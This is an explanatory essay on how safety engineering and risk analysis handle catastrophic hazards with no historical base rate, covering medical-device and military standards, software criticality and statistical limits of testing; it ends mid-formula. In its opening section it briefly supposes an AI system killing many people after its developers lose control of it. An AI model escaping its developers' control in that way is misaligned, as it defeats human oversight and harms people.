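# Characterising catastrophic hazards that have no historical base rate, in safety engineering and AI forecasting

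## What it means to characterise a hazard that has never happened

A catastrophic hazard without a historical base rate is one that could cause very great harm but has never done so. Examples include a pandemic that someone starts deliberately with an engineered pathogen, and an AI system that kills large numbers of people after its developers lose control of it. Engineers, regulators and AI developers have to decide what to do about these hazards without being able to look up how often such events happen.

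Safety engineers and AI forecasters both work on this problem. Safety engineers find and control dangers in aircraft, reactors, weapons and medical devices, if possible before anyone is hurt, and they have written rules for hazards that have no accident statistics. AI forecasters, whose field is younger, estimate when AI systems will reach particular abilities and how likely various harms are, often with few past cases to draw on.

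### The basic terms

Safety engineers distinguish between a hazard and a risk, though the two words mean much the same in everyday speech. The international standard *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019) defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and risk is the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. These definitions also work well outside medicine.

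Severity means how bad the harm would be if it occurred, and analysts have to judge it separately from how likely the harm is. ISO/TR 24971, which India adopted unchanged as *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2023), advises keeping any element of probability out of the severity levels.

By definition, a condition can be a hazard without ever having hurt anyone. The US Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012) defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition" that could lead to death, injury or loss. A badly placed wire is therefore already a hazard when the first device leaves the factory.

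Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrated the difference between hazard and risk with the ocean. The ocean is a hazard. Someone who crosses it in a rowing boat runs a great risk, and someone who crosses it on a large liner runs a small one. They also gave a formal version. A risk analyst has three questions to answer: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Write s for a scenario, p for its probability and x for its consequence, and the risk is the whole list of triplets:

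R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick obtained the hazard by striking out the middle term:

H = {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}

An analyst who has no probabilities can still describe a hazard fully, but the description of the risk will be incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the popular formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates unlikely disasters with likely small losses. Under that formula, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equals one certain death, yet few people would prepare for the two in the same way.

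A base rate is how often an event has happened among comparable past cases. Kaplan and Garrick's example is a turbine trip, or sudden shutdown, at one power plant. Analysts can count the trips at that plant and divide by its years of operation. They can also count trips at similar plants. If those plants had five trips in 100 combined years of operation, the base rate would be one trip in 20 years. But analysts have to decide which plants are similar enough to include, and a different choice can give a different rate.

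Characterising a hazard means documenting its causes, how it could lead to harm, its severity, its likelihood as far as anyone knows it, and the uncertainty in each.

### Two meanings of probability

The word "probability" has caused at least as much trouble as "risk". According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *SRA Glossary* (2020), nobody can define it meaningfully without referring to different types of probability, two of which matter here.

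A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as the share of 10,000 coin tosses that come up heads. It is a fact about the world that people can measure, at least in principle. A degree of belief is a number that expresses how confident someone is, given what they know. It can apply to an event that will happen once or not at all, such as a mission to Mars, the example Kaplan (1997) gave in *The Words of Risk Analysis*.

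Kaplan and Garrick used a lottery basket to give numerical statements of confidence a clear meaning. Suppose you draw one coupon blindfolded from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. They call your degree of confidence that the number will be 632 or less "probability 0.632". If you then give your horse a 0.632 chance of winning tomorrow, other people know how confident you are, even though tomorrow's race has no frequency. The frequency in the basket is used only to define the scale.

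An analyst can also combine the two ideas. An engineer may not know what fraction of wires will crack, but may be 90% confident that the fraction is below 2%. The fraction is a frequency and the 90% is a degree of belief. Kaplan considered this combined format the most useful because it lets an analyst state a rate and the doubt about that rate separately. The doubt shrinks as data accumulate. *Vulnerability (degree)*, an entry in the drilling-industry glossary IADC Lexicon, notes that degrees of belief approach the observed frequency when data are plentiful, so the distinction matters most when data are scarce.

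The basket comparison defines what a degree of belief means, but it does not show that any particular belief is well supported. Confidence of 0.632 about the coupon rests on a known number of coupons in a well-mixed basket, while the same figure for an unprecedented disaster might rest on a detailed model or on a hunch. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical information must arrive at identical probabilities. Their claim describes ideal reasoners, and how close real experts come to this ideal is an empirical question.

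### An ordinary case: the electric shock

The Bureau of Indian Standards guide gives a worked example in which none of this causes much difficulty. An insulated wire that can carry 220 volts runs beneath the cover of a medical device. Four events have to occur before the user is exposed to a live, bare wire, and one more step leads to a death.

| Event | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
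|---|---|---|
| Cracks damage the insulation | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| The insulation falls off the wire | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The user connects the device and turns it on | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The user removes the cover | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The user touches the wire and dies | 0.001 | 1 in 100 million |

The first four rows multiply to 1 in 100,000, the probability of the hazardous situation. The last row is the probability that this situation causes a death. For milder outcomes, that row is replaced by the chance that the user touches the wire and feels a shock, which is 0.1, or the chance of a burn, which is 0.01. The overall probability is then 1 in a million for a shock and 1 in 10 million for a burn.

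Multiplying the figures is valid only if the events are independent, or if each figure is the chance of that step once the earlier steps have happened. Cracked insulation presumably falls off more readily than sound insulation, so the 0.1 in the second row makes most sense as a figure for wires that have already cracked. It is also unclear from the example whether the numbers apply to one use of the device or to its whole life, which anyone relying on "1 in 100 million" would need to know.

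Still, a manufacturer could in principle measure every factor. Engineers could age a few thousand wires in a laboratory and count the cracks. They could run a trial and count how many users open the cover. Injury data on shocks at 220 volts would help with the last row. Expert judgement can supplement such evidence instead of having to replace it.

A company can estimate the probability that its device will kill someone even if no one has died. Suppose it calculates that each device has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a death, and it has sold a million devices. There is then about a 99% chance that it has seen no deaths. The company would have no past deaths from which to work out a base rate, but it would still have good grounds for its estimate, because each step on the way to a death has a base rate of its own. Estimating the probability is much harder when there is no data on the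 steps either.

### Three ways to lack a base rate

A base rate is the number of events divided by the amount of experience in which they could have occurred. It can be missing for different reasons, and the reason affects what an analyst can do about it.

A new technology offers hardly any experience on which to base an estimate of its hazards, and advanced AI is the clearest current example. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the uncertainty about advanced AI to the lack of historical data, but also to outside researchers' lack of access and the way developers make these systems. Developers train a system by fitting an enormous number of internal values to data, not by designing each part, so they have no complete blueprint from which to predict how it will fail. The maker of a new infusion pump also starts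 without field data, but can take the pump apart and test its wiring. The lack of data eases as experience with a technology builds up, though each new AI ability starts with no record.

Other events are too rare to have appeared in the available experience. Kaplan described a test in which a hundred mice receive a low dose of a substance and none falls ill. If the true illness rate were one in ten, the probability of this result would be about 3 in 100,000, which rules out that rate. But the probability would be about 90% if the rate were one in a thousand, and about 99% if it were one in ten thousand, so the test can't distinguish between those two rates. Testing thousands more mice could, but for many catastrophes there is no equivalent way to collect more data.

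The last case is an event that would leave no observers, such as an asteroid impact that killed every human being. Anyone who counts such impacts in human history will find zero, no matter how frequent they are, because nobody would be left to count after one. Theorists disagree about how much people may infer from their own survival, but it is not an ordinary run of safe trials, however long it lasts. Evidence of how often such impacts happen has to come from elsewhere, such as smaller impacts or craters on the Moon.

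One hazard can have more than one of these problems. An AI system that killed everyone would be a new technology and would also leave no observers.

### Two opposite mistakes

An analyst who has to report on a hazard that has never happened can leave it out because it has no known probability, or invent a probability in order to include it.

A hazard left out of a risk analysis counts as zero in the total, and nobody designs a safeguard against it. Kaplan and Garrick mention a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If someone had asked him beforehand whether it was risky to put his hand in the mailbox, he would have said of course not. He had probably done so safely for years, but always before the snake was there. Partly for this reason, safety standards require manufacturers to deal with a hazard even when they cannot estimate its probability.

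Inventing a number causes a different problem, which is that readers can mistake it for a measurement. In the electric shock example, if nobody has studied how often users remove the cover, an analyst might enter 0.1 because it seems about right. The answer is still 1 in 100 million, and a reader can't tell which row was made up. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give numbers disproportionate weight, especially numbers that look precise, even when their accuracy is doubtful. Stating a figure more precisely than the evidence supports is called spurious precision.

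Sources disagree about how to avoid these mistakes. Kaplan and Garrick rejected the complaint that analysts cannot use probability when data are insufficient, because they saw probability as the tool for reasoning without enough data. According to the guide on ISO 14971, a qualitative judgement by experts is preferable to a highly uncertain quantitative estimate. The two positions are closer than they look, since Kaplan and Garrick would also have rejected a bare 0.1. They wanted a curve over the possible values, which would be very wide when there was little evidence. A verbal label does not solve the problem either, because an expert who calls an event "unlikely" has still judged its probability, and readers do not know what range the word covers unless someone has defined it.

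### What a characterisation can contain besides a probability

An analyst without a usable probability still has plenty to write down:

- The causal path. Touzet and colleagues want each scenario to name the initiating hazard, the conditions it depends on, the events in causal order (human actions included), the barriers that might stop it, and the final harm.
- Severity, for each harm in which the path could end. The bare wire can cause discomfort, a burn or a death, and the worst outcome is not the only one worth recording.
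- Who faces the hazard, how many of them there are, for how long and in what circumstances. The National Academies' *Glossary* counts people as affected even if they are unaware of the possible harm, which brings in bystanders as well as users.
- Reversibility. The Department of Defense uses it to separate its two highest severity categories: significant environmental damage is "catastrophic" if it is irreversible and "critical" if it is reversible.
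- Warning signs that someone could notice before the harm occurs. A technician might find cracked insulation at a routine service, long before anyone touches the wire. For a hazard that has never happened, signs of this kind may be the only data that arrive in time.
- Controls, and any proof that they work. Some controls do not depend on a probability at all. A device that runs below 42 volts gives a milder shock however often users open the cover.
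- The strength of the evidence behind each entry, whether that is a test, a field record, an analogy with another technology or one expert's opinion. For the electric shock this would mean one more column in the table, and a reader could then see which row was the guess.

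## How safety standards treat a hazard whose probability cannot be estimated

Engineers regularly meet hazards whose probability they cannot estimate, and some safety standards have explicit rules for them. Makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971 and its guide, ISO/TR 24971. Contractors who build equipment for the US military follow MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard. Under both standards, these hazards stay on record and someone has to act on them.

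### Faults without a failure rate

Engineers distinguish between random and systematic faults. A random fault comes from a physical or chemical process such as corrosion, contamination or wear. If a factory makes 100,000 identical circuits, some will fail each year, and engineers can count the failures to work out a rate. A systematic fault is an error in the design, software, production process or instructions. It causes a failure whenever a particular combination of conditions occurs, and otherwise stays hidden.

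The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the guide gives several examples. A designer specifies the wrong fuse rating, so the fuse fails to protect anyone. A programmer makes no provision for a full database, so the software may overwrite old data. A factory uses a fluid that boils below body temperature, and traces of it could enter a patient's blood and cause an embolism.

Counting failures does not work well for systematic faults such as software errors. Every copy of a program contains the same error, so testing 1,000 copies in the same way reveals no more than testing one. The chance of failure depends on how often the triggering conditions come up in real use, and an engineer who knew those conditions would correct the error. According to the guide, measuring the frequency of systematic faults takes extensive data, and experts have not agreed on a method for estimating it. The guide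 recommends concentrating on preventing such faults.

The guide's list of hard-to-estimate probabilities includes software failure, sabotage, some toxic effects that may have no safe dose, and new hazards that scientists do not yet understand, so the rules that follow apply beyond software. The guide's example of a new hazard is the agent that causes BSE, or mad cow disease. Nobody can quantify the risk of transmission without knowing precisely how infectious the agent is.

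### The medical-device rule, step by step

ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to keep a risk management file that covers the device from its conception to its disposal. For every hazard on file, a reader must be able to trace the analysis, the evaluation, the controls, the checks on those controls and the risk that remains. This applies even when nobody can estimate the probability of harm. In that case, clause 5.5 requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and use the list in evaluating and controlling the risk.

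The manufacturer also has to set criteria for acceptable risk, and the guide recommends doing so before the assessment starts so that the results don't influence them. The criteria have to cover hazards whose probability cannot be estimated, and for those hazards they can depend on severity alone.

Next, the manufacturer estimates whatever it can. Even without an exact figure, it might be able to give a broad range or an upper bound, which is a value that the true probability is unlikely to exceed. For instance, it may not know how many users tamper with a device but still have good evidence that fewer than one in 1,000 do.

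The guide recommends expert judgement over a highly uncertain number only when there are too few data for adequate confidence in a quantitative estimate. This is typical of new devices, because suitable data may not be available until the manufacturer validates the design or sells the product. The experts then place the hazard on a scale of at least three explicitly defined levels, which should have more levels only if the experts are more confident. The manufacturer should support their judgement with tests, simulations or field data wherever possible.

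This advice protects against spurious precision, but a scale with only three levels also loses information. In the guide's sample scale, the lowest level means that an event is unlikely to happen during the lifetime of the device. That description would fit a fatal failure in one device in 100 or in one in 100 million. For a very severe harm, that difference could decide whether anyone should sell the device.

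Often the manufacturer can estimate one part of the path to harm but not another. As in the electric shock example, the probability of harm is the chance of a hazardous situation (P₁) multiplied by the chance that this situation leads to harm (P₂):

P = P₁ × P₂

If one factor is unknown, the manufacturer can set it to 1, which treats the event as certain. No probability is greater than 1, so the product is an upper bound as long as the other factor is right.

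Suppose nobody can estimate how often a program will expose a patient to a fault, but good clinical data show that exposure kills one patient in 10 million. If P₁, the probability of exposure, is set to 1, the probability of death is at most 1 in 10 million per use, which the company may be able to treat as negligible. If exposure kills one patient in three, the upper limit is 1 in 3, and the company has to reduce the risk. The true risk could be much lower, but only if exposure is rare, which nobody has measured. The method helps least when the fatality rate is between these extremes. If exposure kills one patient in 10,000, the true risk could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 10,000, and the company may not know whether that is good enough.

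If the manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm at all, it evaluates the risk on severity alone. The guide recommends controls that prevent the hazardous situation entirely or stop it from leading to harm. If neither is possible, the controls should make the harm less severe. In general, a safe design is better than a protective device, which is better than a warning. For example, a syringe that destroys itself after one use is safer than one with a label against reuse, and the manufacturer doesn't need to estimate how many nurses would ignore the label to know this.

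The last step is to decide how rigorous design, production and maintenance should be. The worse the possible harm and the weaker the safeguards outside the device, the more rigorous this work should be. According to the guide, a manufacturer can presume that more rigorous work will leave fewer systematic faults of some kinds. This is reasonable but only a presumption, and a company that doubles its code reviews cannot say how much it has reduced the chance of a death.

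IEC 62304 (2006), the international standard for medical device software, similarly requires manufacturers to assume that the software will fail and to assign it to class A, B or C according to the injury that could follow. Class C covers death and serious injury and requires the most thorough development work. A safeguard outside the software, such as a hardware cut-out, can justify a lower class.

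### The American military standard

Under MIL-STD-882E, an analyst gives each hazard a severity category and a probability level. A matrix then converts the pair into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. The top severity category, "catastrophic", starts at a single death or a loss of $10 million.

The Department of Defense describes probability levels in words, from "frequent" down to "improbable". An improbable accident is one so unlikely that people can assume it may never happen in the life of an item. The department generally prefers representative data on how often a hazard causes accidents, but when no such data exist, it considers reliance on the verbal descriptions "necessary and appropriate".

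Earlier editions gave numbers a larger role. McAllister and Turner, in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, trace the verbal levels to the 1977 edition and the first quantitative matrix to the 1993 edition. They report that a committee chose the numbers. There were too few levels for each to cover a single factor of ten, so the committee jumped from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. The latter figure originated with munitions, where people chose it because it seemed "unapproachable". Gill (2012) explains in *MIL-STD-882E* that the 2012 edition moved the numerical definitions from the table that contractors must use to an appendix, as an example. The mandatory text still equates "improbable" with less than about one in a million.

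A study sponsored by the Office of the Secretary of Defense prompted this retreat. According to Smith's slides, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the study found that requiring quantitative analyses would be problematic and could lead to "erroneous conclusions" or a "false sense of certainty". The slides give no title, author or data for the study, so the strength of its evidence is hard to judge.

Smith suggested using numbers for high-consequence hazards and verbal ratings for programmes with little or no failure data. A catastrophic hazard without a base rate belongs in both groups. An example in the slides shows that verbal ratings can be ambiguous even when data are plentiful. The US military had about 20,000 armoured MRAP vehicles in the field in September 2012, and it had recorded 751 rollovers in just under five years, 21 of them fatal to Americans. Smith rated the probability as "occasional".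 That matches the numbers in the appendix for fatal rollovers, at roughly 1 per 1,000 vehicles, but the rate for all rollovers, nearly 4 per 100 vehicles, would be "probable".

A catastrophic hazard cannot be rated Low in the matrix, whichever probability level the analyst chooses. The risk is High if the accident is frequent, probable or occasional, Serious if it is remote, and Medium if it is improbable. An analyst who believes that the chance of a fatal accident is one in a billion still has to record a Medium risk, and an authorised official has to accept that risk before anyone is exposed to it. If the risk is Serious or High, a representative of the users also has to agree.

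Only eliminating a hazard removes it from the scale, and the 2012 edition added a separate level for eliminated hazards. Training, warnings and protective equipment never justify that level, because they leave the hazard in place.

The effect of a Medium rating depends on what an organisation does with it. At AEDC, a US Air Force test complex, staff record both Medium and Low risks from the matrix as "Low Risk". A squadron commander or director approves them, and staff review them every three years or whenever someone modifies the system. An improbable catastrophe stays on file, as the standard requires, but it gets the same approval and review as an improbable minor injury.

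### Rating software by how much it controls

MIL-STD-882E, a Department of Defense standard, has separate rules for software. It describes the probability that a single software function will fail as "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out basing the figure on historical data. Most software is specific to one application, so engineers cannot apply one program's failure rate to another the way they can with a standard bolt or circuit. Instead, the analyst combines severity with the degree of control the software has over the hardware to get a software criticality index, which determines the minimum checks.

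| What the software does | Index | Minimum checks |
|---|---|---|
| Controls dangerous hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything to step in safely | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| Controls dangerous hardware, but independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | The same |
| Issues commands that something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 | The same, without the analysis of code |
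| Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| Has no effect on safety | 5 | None |

The index determines how much work the programme has to do before anyone judges the risk. It resembles a risk rating but isn't one, and it doesn't take the likelihood of an accident into account.

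If the programme leaves out some of the checks for index 1 software, it must record the software's contribution to risk as HIGH. The programme manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing checks or prepare a formal case for accepting a HIGH risk. The entry is SERIOUS for index 2 and MEDIUM for index 3. This rule gives the contractor a reason to do the checks, because it treats a danger that nobody has studied as a large risk, whereas an ordinary risk total would count it as zero.

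The Department of Defense issued Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E in September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the edits, which mostly add the protection of civilians to the standard's aims and requirements. None of the listed edits alters the risk matrix or the rules on software. Hales also reports that a working group looked for an outside standard to replace MIL-STD-882E. It rejected the best candidate, partly because that standard had no mandatory matrix and did not require anyone to approve a risk before people were exposed to it. By October 2024, the group had found 62 gaps in the existing text, and the Air Force was to prepare a new edition if the Department approved one (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*).

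### One valve under both standards

Suppose a company develops a ventilator for military field hospitals, so both standards apply. Software alone opens and closes the valve that lets compressed air into the patient's lungs. If the software holds the valve open, the pressure can rupture a lung before a nurse can react. The software is new and has never failed.

The company first follows the medical rule. The hazard is air pressure, the hazardous situation is a patient connected to a valve that stays open, and the worst harm is death. The company has no basis for estimating how often the software will fail, so it sets that probability to 1. Suppose such pressure kills three in ten patients, according to medical data. The upper bound is then 0.3 deaths per treatment, which is unacceptable, so the company considers risk controls.

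The guide happens to list controls for just this kind of failure. The best is a blower too weak to produce a dangerous pressure, because it makes the software's reliability irrelevant. If some patients need the higher pressure, the company can fit a mechanical relief valve that opens by itself. Suppose tests show that the relief valve fails to open once in 100,000 times. The calculation becomes:

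1 × 0.00001 × 0.3 = 0.000003

Even if the software failed during every treatment, about three patients in a million would die. The company therefore does not need to know how reliable its software is, but it does need to be sure that the test figure is right and that nothing could disable the software and the relief valve together. Whether three in a million is acceptable depends on the criteria the company set at the start.

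Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, proposed a similar calculation for military systems. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of how individual failures combine to cause an accident. Smith set the probability of each software failure to 1 and examined how this changed the probability of the accident. For the ventilator without a relief valve, the accident would become almost certain, which confirms that the software has sole control.

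Under MIL-STD-882E, a hazard that could kill someone is catastrophic. If software controls such a hazard with no possibility of safe intervention, its software criticality index is 1, and the company must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code and test it in depth. If the company skips the code analysis, the risk is recorded as HIGH. Adding a relief valve might move the software to the second row of the standard's criticality table, but the index and the required checks would stay the same.

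Tests might reveal that a rare sequence of button presses holds the valve open. Under sample criteria in an appendix to the standard, the risk rating for such a defect depends on how many independent safeguards remain to prevent a catastrophic accident. The risk is High with none, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three.

A more reliable relief valve therefore improves the figure in the medical calculation, but under the appendix's criteria the valve counts as one safeguard whether it fails once in 100 times or once in 100,000. Counting safeguards is cruder, but it requires no failure data, and the company cannot improve its rating with an optimistic test result.

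### Related rules in other fields

CS-25, the European certification rules for large aeroplanes, requires catastrophic failure conditions to be extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. It also requires that no single failure cause such a condition. This second requirement applies regardless of probability, so a designer cannot meet it by proving that a part almost never breaks. A ventilator without a relief valve would fail the same requirement, however good its software was.

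Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis that does not use probabilities. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Traditional Hazard Analysis* describe hazard analysis as "investigating an accident before it happens". In STPA, analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to the controller. Then they ask whether each command could be dangerous if it is missing, comes when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long. Finally they look for what could cause each dangerous case.

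This can identify accidents in which no part fails. The ventilator's sensor might work as designed but report the pressure half a second late, so that the software keeps the valve open too long. A fault tree that included only part failures would miss this.

STPA produces a list of dangerous scenarios without ranking them, and a large project may have hundreds. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis, combines STPA with a new risk matrix as an alternative to the one in MIL-STD-882E. The new matrix uses how effective the safeguards are as a proxy for probability. Engineers can often assess a safeguard when they cannot assess the threat, but the proxy will mislead them if one threat arises every day and another once in a century.

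Regulators of genetically modified organisms face a similar lack of data. Under Annex III of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety (2000), an international treaty, they should not necessarily take a lack of scientific knowledge or consensus as a sign of a particular level of risk, of no risk or of an acceptable risk. It is therefore a mistake to argue that a new crop must be safe because nobody has found any harm, or that it must be dangerous because nobody has studied it.

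The HIGH entry for unchecked software in MIL-STD-882E is better understood as an instruction about who has to make the next decision and how much evidence they are missing. It would be a mistake to read it as a finding that the software is likely to fail.

### Does severity alone make every catastrophe equal?

One objection to rating hazards on severity alone is that every story ending in millions of deaths gets the top rating, however far-fetched it is. Anyone with enough imagination can invent such a story about a ventilator, a fuse or a database, so a company with limited staff would not know what to work on first or when to stop.

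Under the standards, a scenario counts as a hazard only when someone can explain how it could happen. A medical manufacturer identifies hazards from the device's characteristics, its intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, then documents the events that could lead to a hazardous situation. Military contractors have to find hazards through a systematic analysis of the hardware, the software, the people who use them and the conditions of use. The sample criteria for software defects cover only normal operation and "credible" abnormal operation. A software fault affecting a ventilator's valve qualifies because an engineer can explain each step from the program to the patient's lung. A scenario in which the ventilator starts a war would need the same kind of explanation to qualify.

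Calling a condition credible, or a misuse foreseeable, still involves judging that it isn't too unlikely. This judgement is much easier to make than a numerical estimate, since an analyst can find an event credible without knowing whether its chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. But MIL-STD-882E does not define "credible", two analysts may disagree about which events qualify, and a contractor who wants to keep an awkward hazard off the record can call it incredible. The test also cannot require a complete understanding of every step leading to harm, because that would have excluded BSE when scientists knew least about it.

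Hazards that pass this test can still be ranked. In the software table, a catastrophic hazard gets one of four index values, depending on how much the software controls. Counting the remaining safeguards separates the hazards further. An engineer can check both the software's control and the safeguards in the design documents, without any record of accidents. For example, a team would work on a valve controlled only by software before one with three independent safeguards.

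Degree of control is not the same as likelihood, though. Two valves under the sole control of software get the same index even if one program has 50 lines and the other has 5 million. The ranking also does not reflect the size of a catastrophe. The top category starts at one death, so a ventilator that could kill a patient and a weapon that could destroy a city are both "catastrophic". This hardly matters for most equipment, but it is a serious weakness for hazards that could kill very many people. A programme can propose more severity categories, subject to formal approval. These would fix the severity scale, but they would not help to rank two equally severe hazards with the same safeguards.

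The military and medical device standards both include a procedure for stopping, so the objection that they demand unlimited work is weaker than it seems. The military list of checks is finite, and when the contractor has completed it, an official accepts or refuses the remaining risk. A medical device manufacturer compares the remaining risk with criteria it set in advance. Both processes can finish without an estimate of the probability. The official's signature shows that a responsible person found the evidence good enough, not that the risk is small. Aviation regulators leave less to judgement: if a single failure could cause a catastrophe, the designer has to change the design.

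## What a record without accidents can show

Under the medical rule, the ventilator company set the probability of a software failure to 1 because it had no basis for a lower figure. Suppose the software has since been used in 1,000 treatments without failing. It clearly does not fail in every treatment, or even in every tenth one, so the company can now use a lower probability. How much lower depends on the length of the record and on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

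### The rule of three

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of failure and no trial affects another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians often draw the line at 5%, and look for the value of p at which a clean record would be that unlikely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

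p ≈ 3/n

The "rule of three" gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the probability of failure after n trials without one. After 1,000 treatments without a software failure, the bound is about 0.003 per treatment. For the hundred healthy mice in Kaplan's example, the upper bound on the illness rate is about 3%. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

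*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% confidence in this bound means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. To calculate that probability, an analyst needs a prior, which describes degrees of belief about the true rate before the trials, and has to update it with the results using Bayes' theorem.

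### How much depends on the prior

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After n trials without a failure, his rule of succession puts the probability of failure in the next trial at 1/(n + 2). A prior devised by the British statistician Harold Jeffreys gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, and the result is 1/(2n + 2). After 100 clean trials, the methods compare as follows:

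| Method | Best estimate of p | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency and rule of three | 0 | 0.030 |
| Laplace | 0.0098 | 0.029 |
| Jeffreys | 0.0050 | 0.019 |

Both priors are meant to assume as little as possible, yet Laplace's best estimate is twice that of Jeffreys. If ten of the 100 trials had failed, the estimates would have been 10.8% and 10.4%, and the choice would hardly have mattered. The prior has the most influence when there are no failures, as with any hazard that has never happened.

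When the record is short, Laplace's answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose a new technology has gone one year without a catastrophe. If a year is one trial, the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is 1 in 3. If a month is one trial, the chance is 48%, and if a day is one trial, it is almost exactly 50%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the 50% as a general result. If an observer with no useful prior beliefs sees a program run for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for as long again.

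### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Aviation regulators allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which is less excessive than it sounds. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if one critical system had that failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

By the rule of three, it takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once per billion hours. That is about 340,000 years for one system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running continuously.

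In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined ways to shorten the testing and found none good enough. One way is to fix each error as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. They fitted such a trend to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Finding the 23rd error alone would take about 340,000 years, which matches the earlier figure by coincidence. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last error would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

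Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program, with a majority vote deciding each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail on about three inputs in a trillion. But some inputs are hard for every team. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

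Testing can easily miss this problem. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An analyst who then assumed independence would consider the system over 300 times safer than it was.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. They supposed that a system needed an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but that testers could run it for only 1,000. In their example, an observer who initially gave the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours would give it 50% after the test, so nearly all the confidence had to come from the prior.

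They doubted that other evidence could justify such a strong prior. If a development method has succeeded in all of its ten previous projects, Laplace's rule still gives a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) that the next product will fall short. Long experience with a program is not conclusive either, because in data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

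Some complex products are extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody could have demonstrated this reliability before the switches went into use. Testing can support more modest targets. Draft guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and about 30,000 trials without a failure are enough to support that figure. The later standard IEC 61508, on electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability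 through statistical testing.

### Assuming only what the evidence supports

Laplace's and Jeffreys' priors assign a probability to every possible range of p, but assessors rarely have evidence that detailed. Conservative Bayesian inference requires assessors to state only the beliefs they can justify, such as 90% confidence that a car meets its design goal. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

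Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would need to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. A widely cited RAND Corporation study gives the same figure. Zhao and colleagues supposed that the developers were aiming for a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and that an assessor was already 90% confident they had succeeded.

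In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the car only just meets its goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly more dangerous than a human driver. Write θ for the prior confidence, g for the fatality rate the developers are aiming for and p for the human rate. After n miles without a fatality, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is:

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

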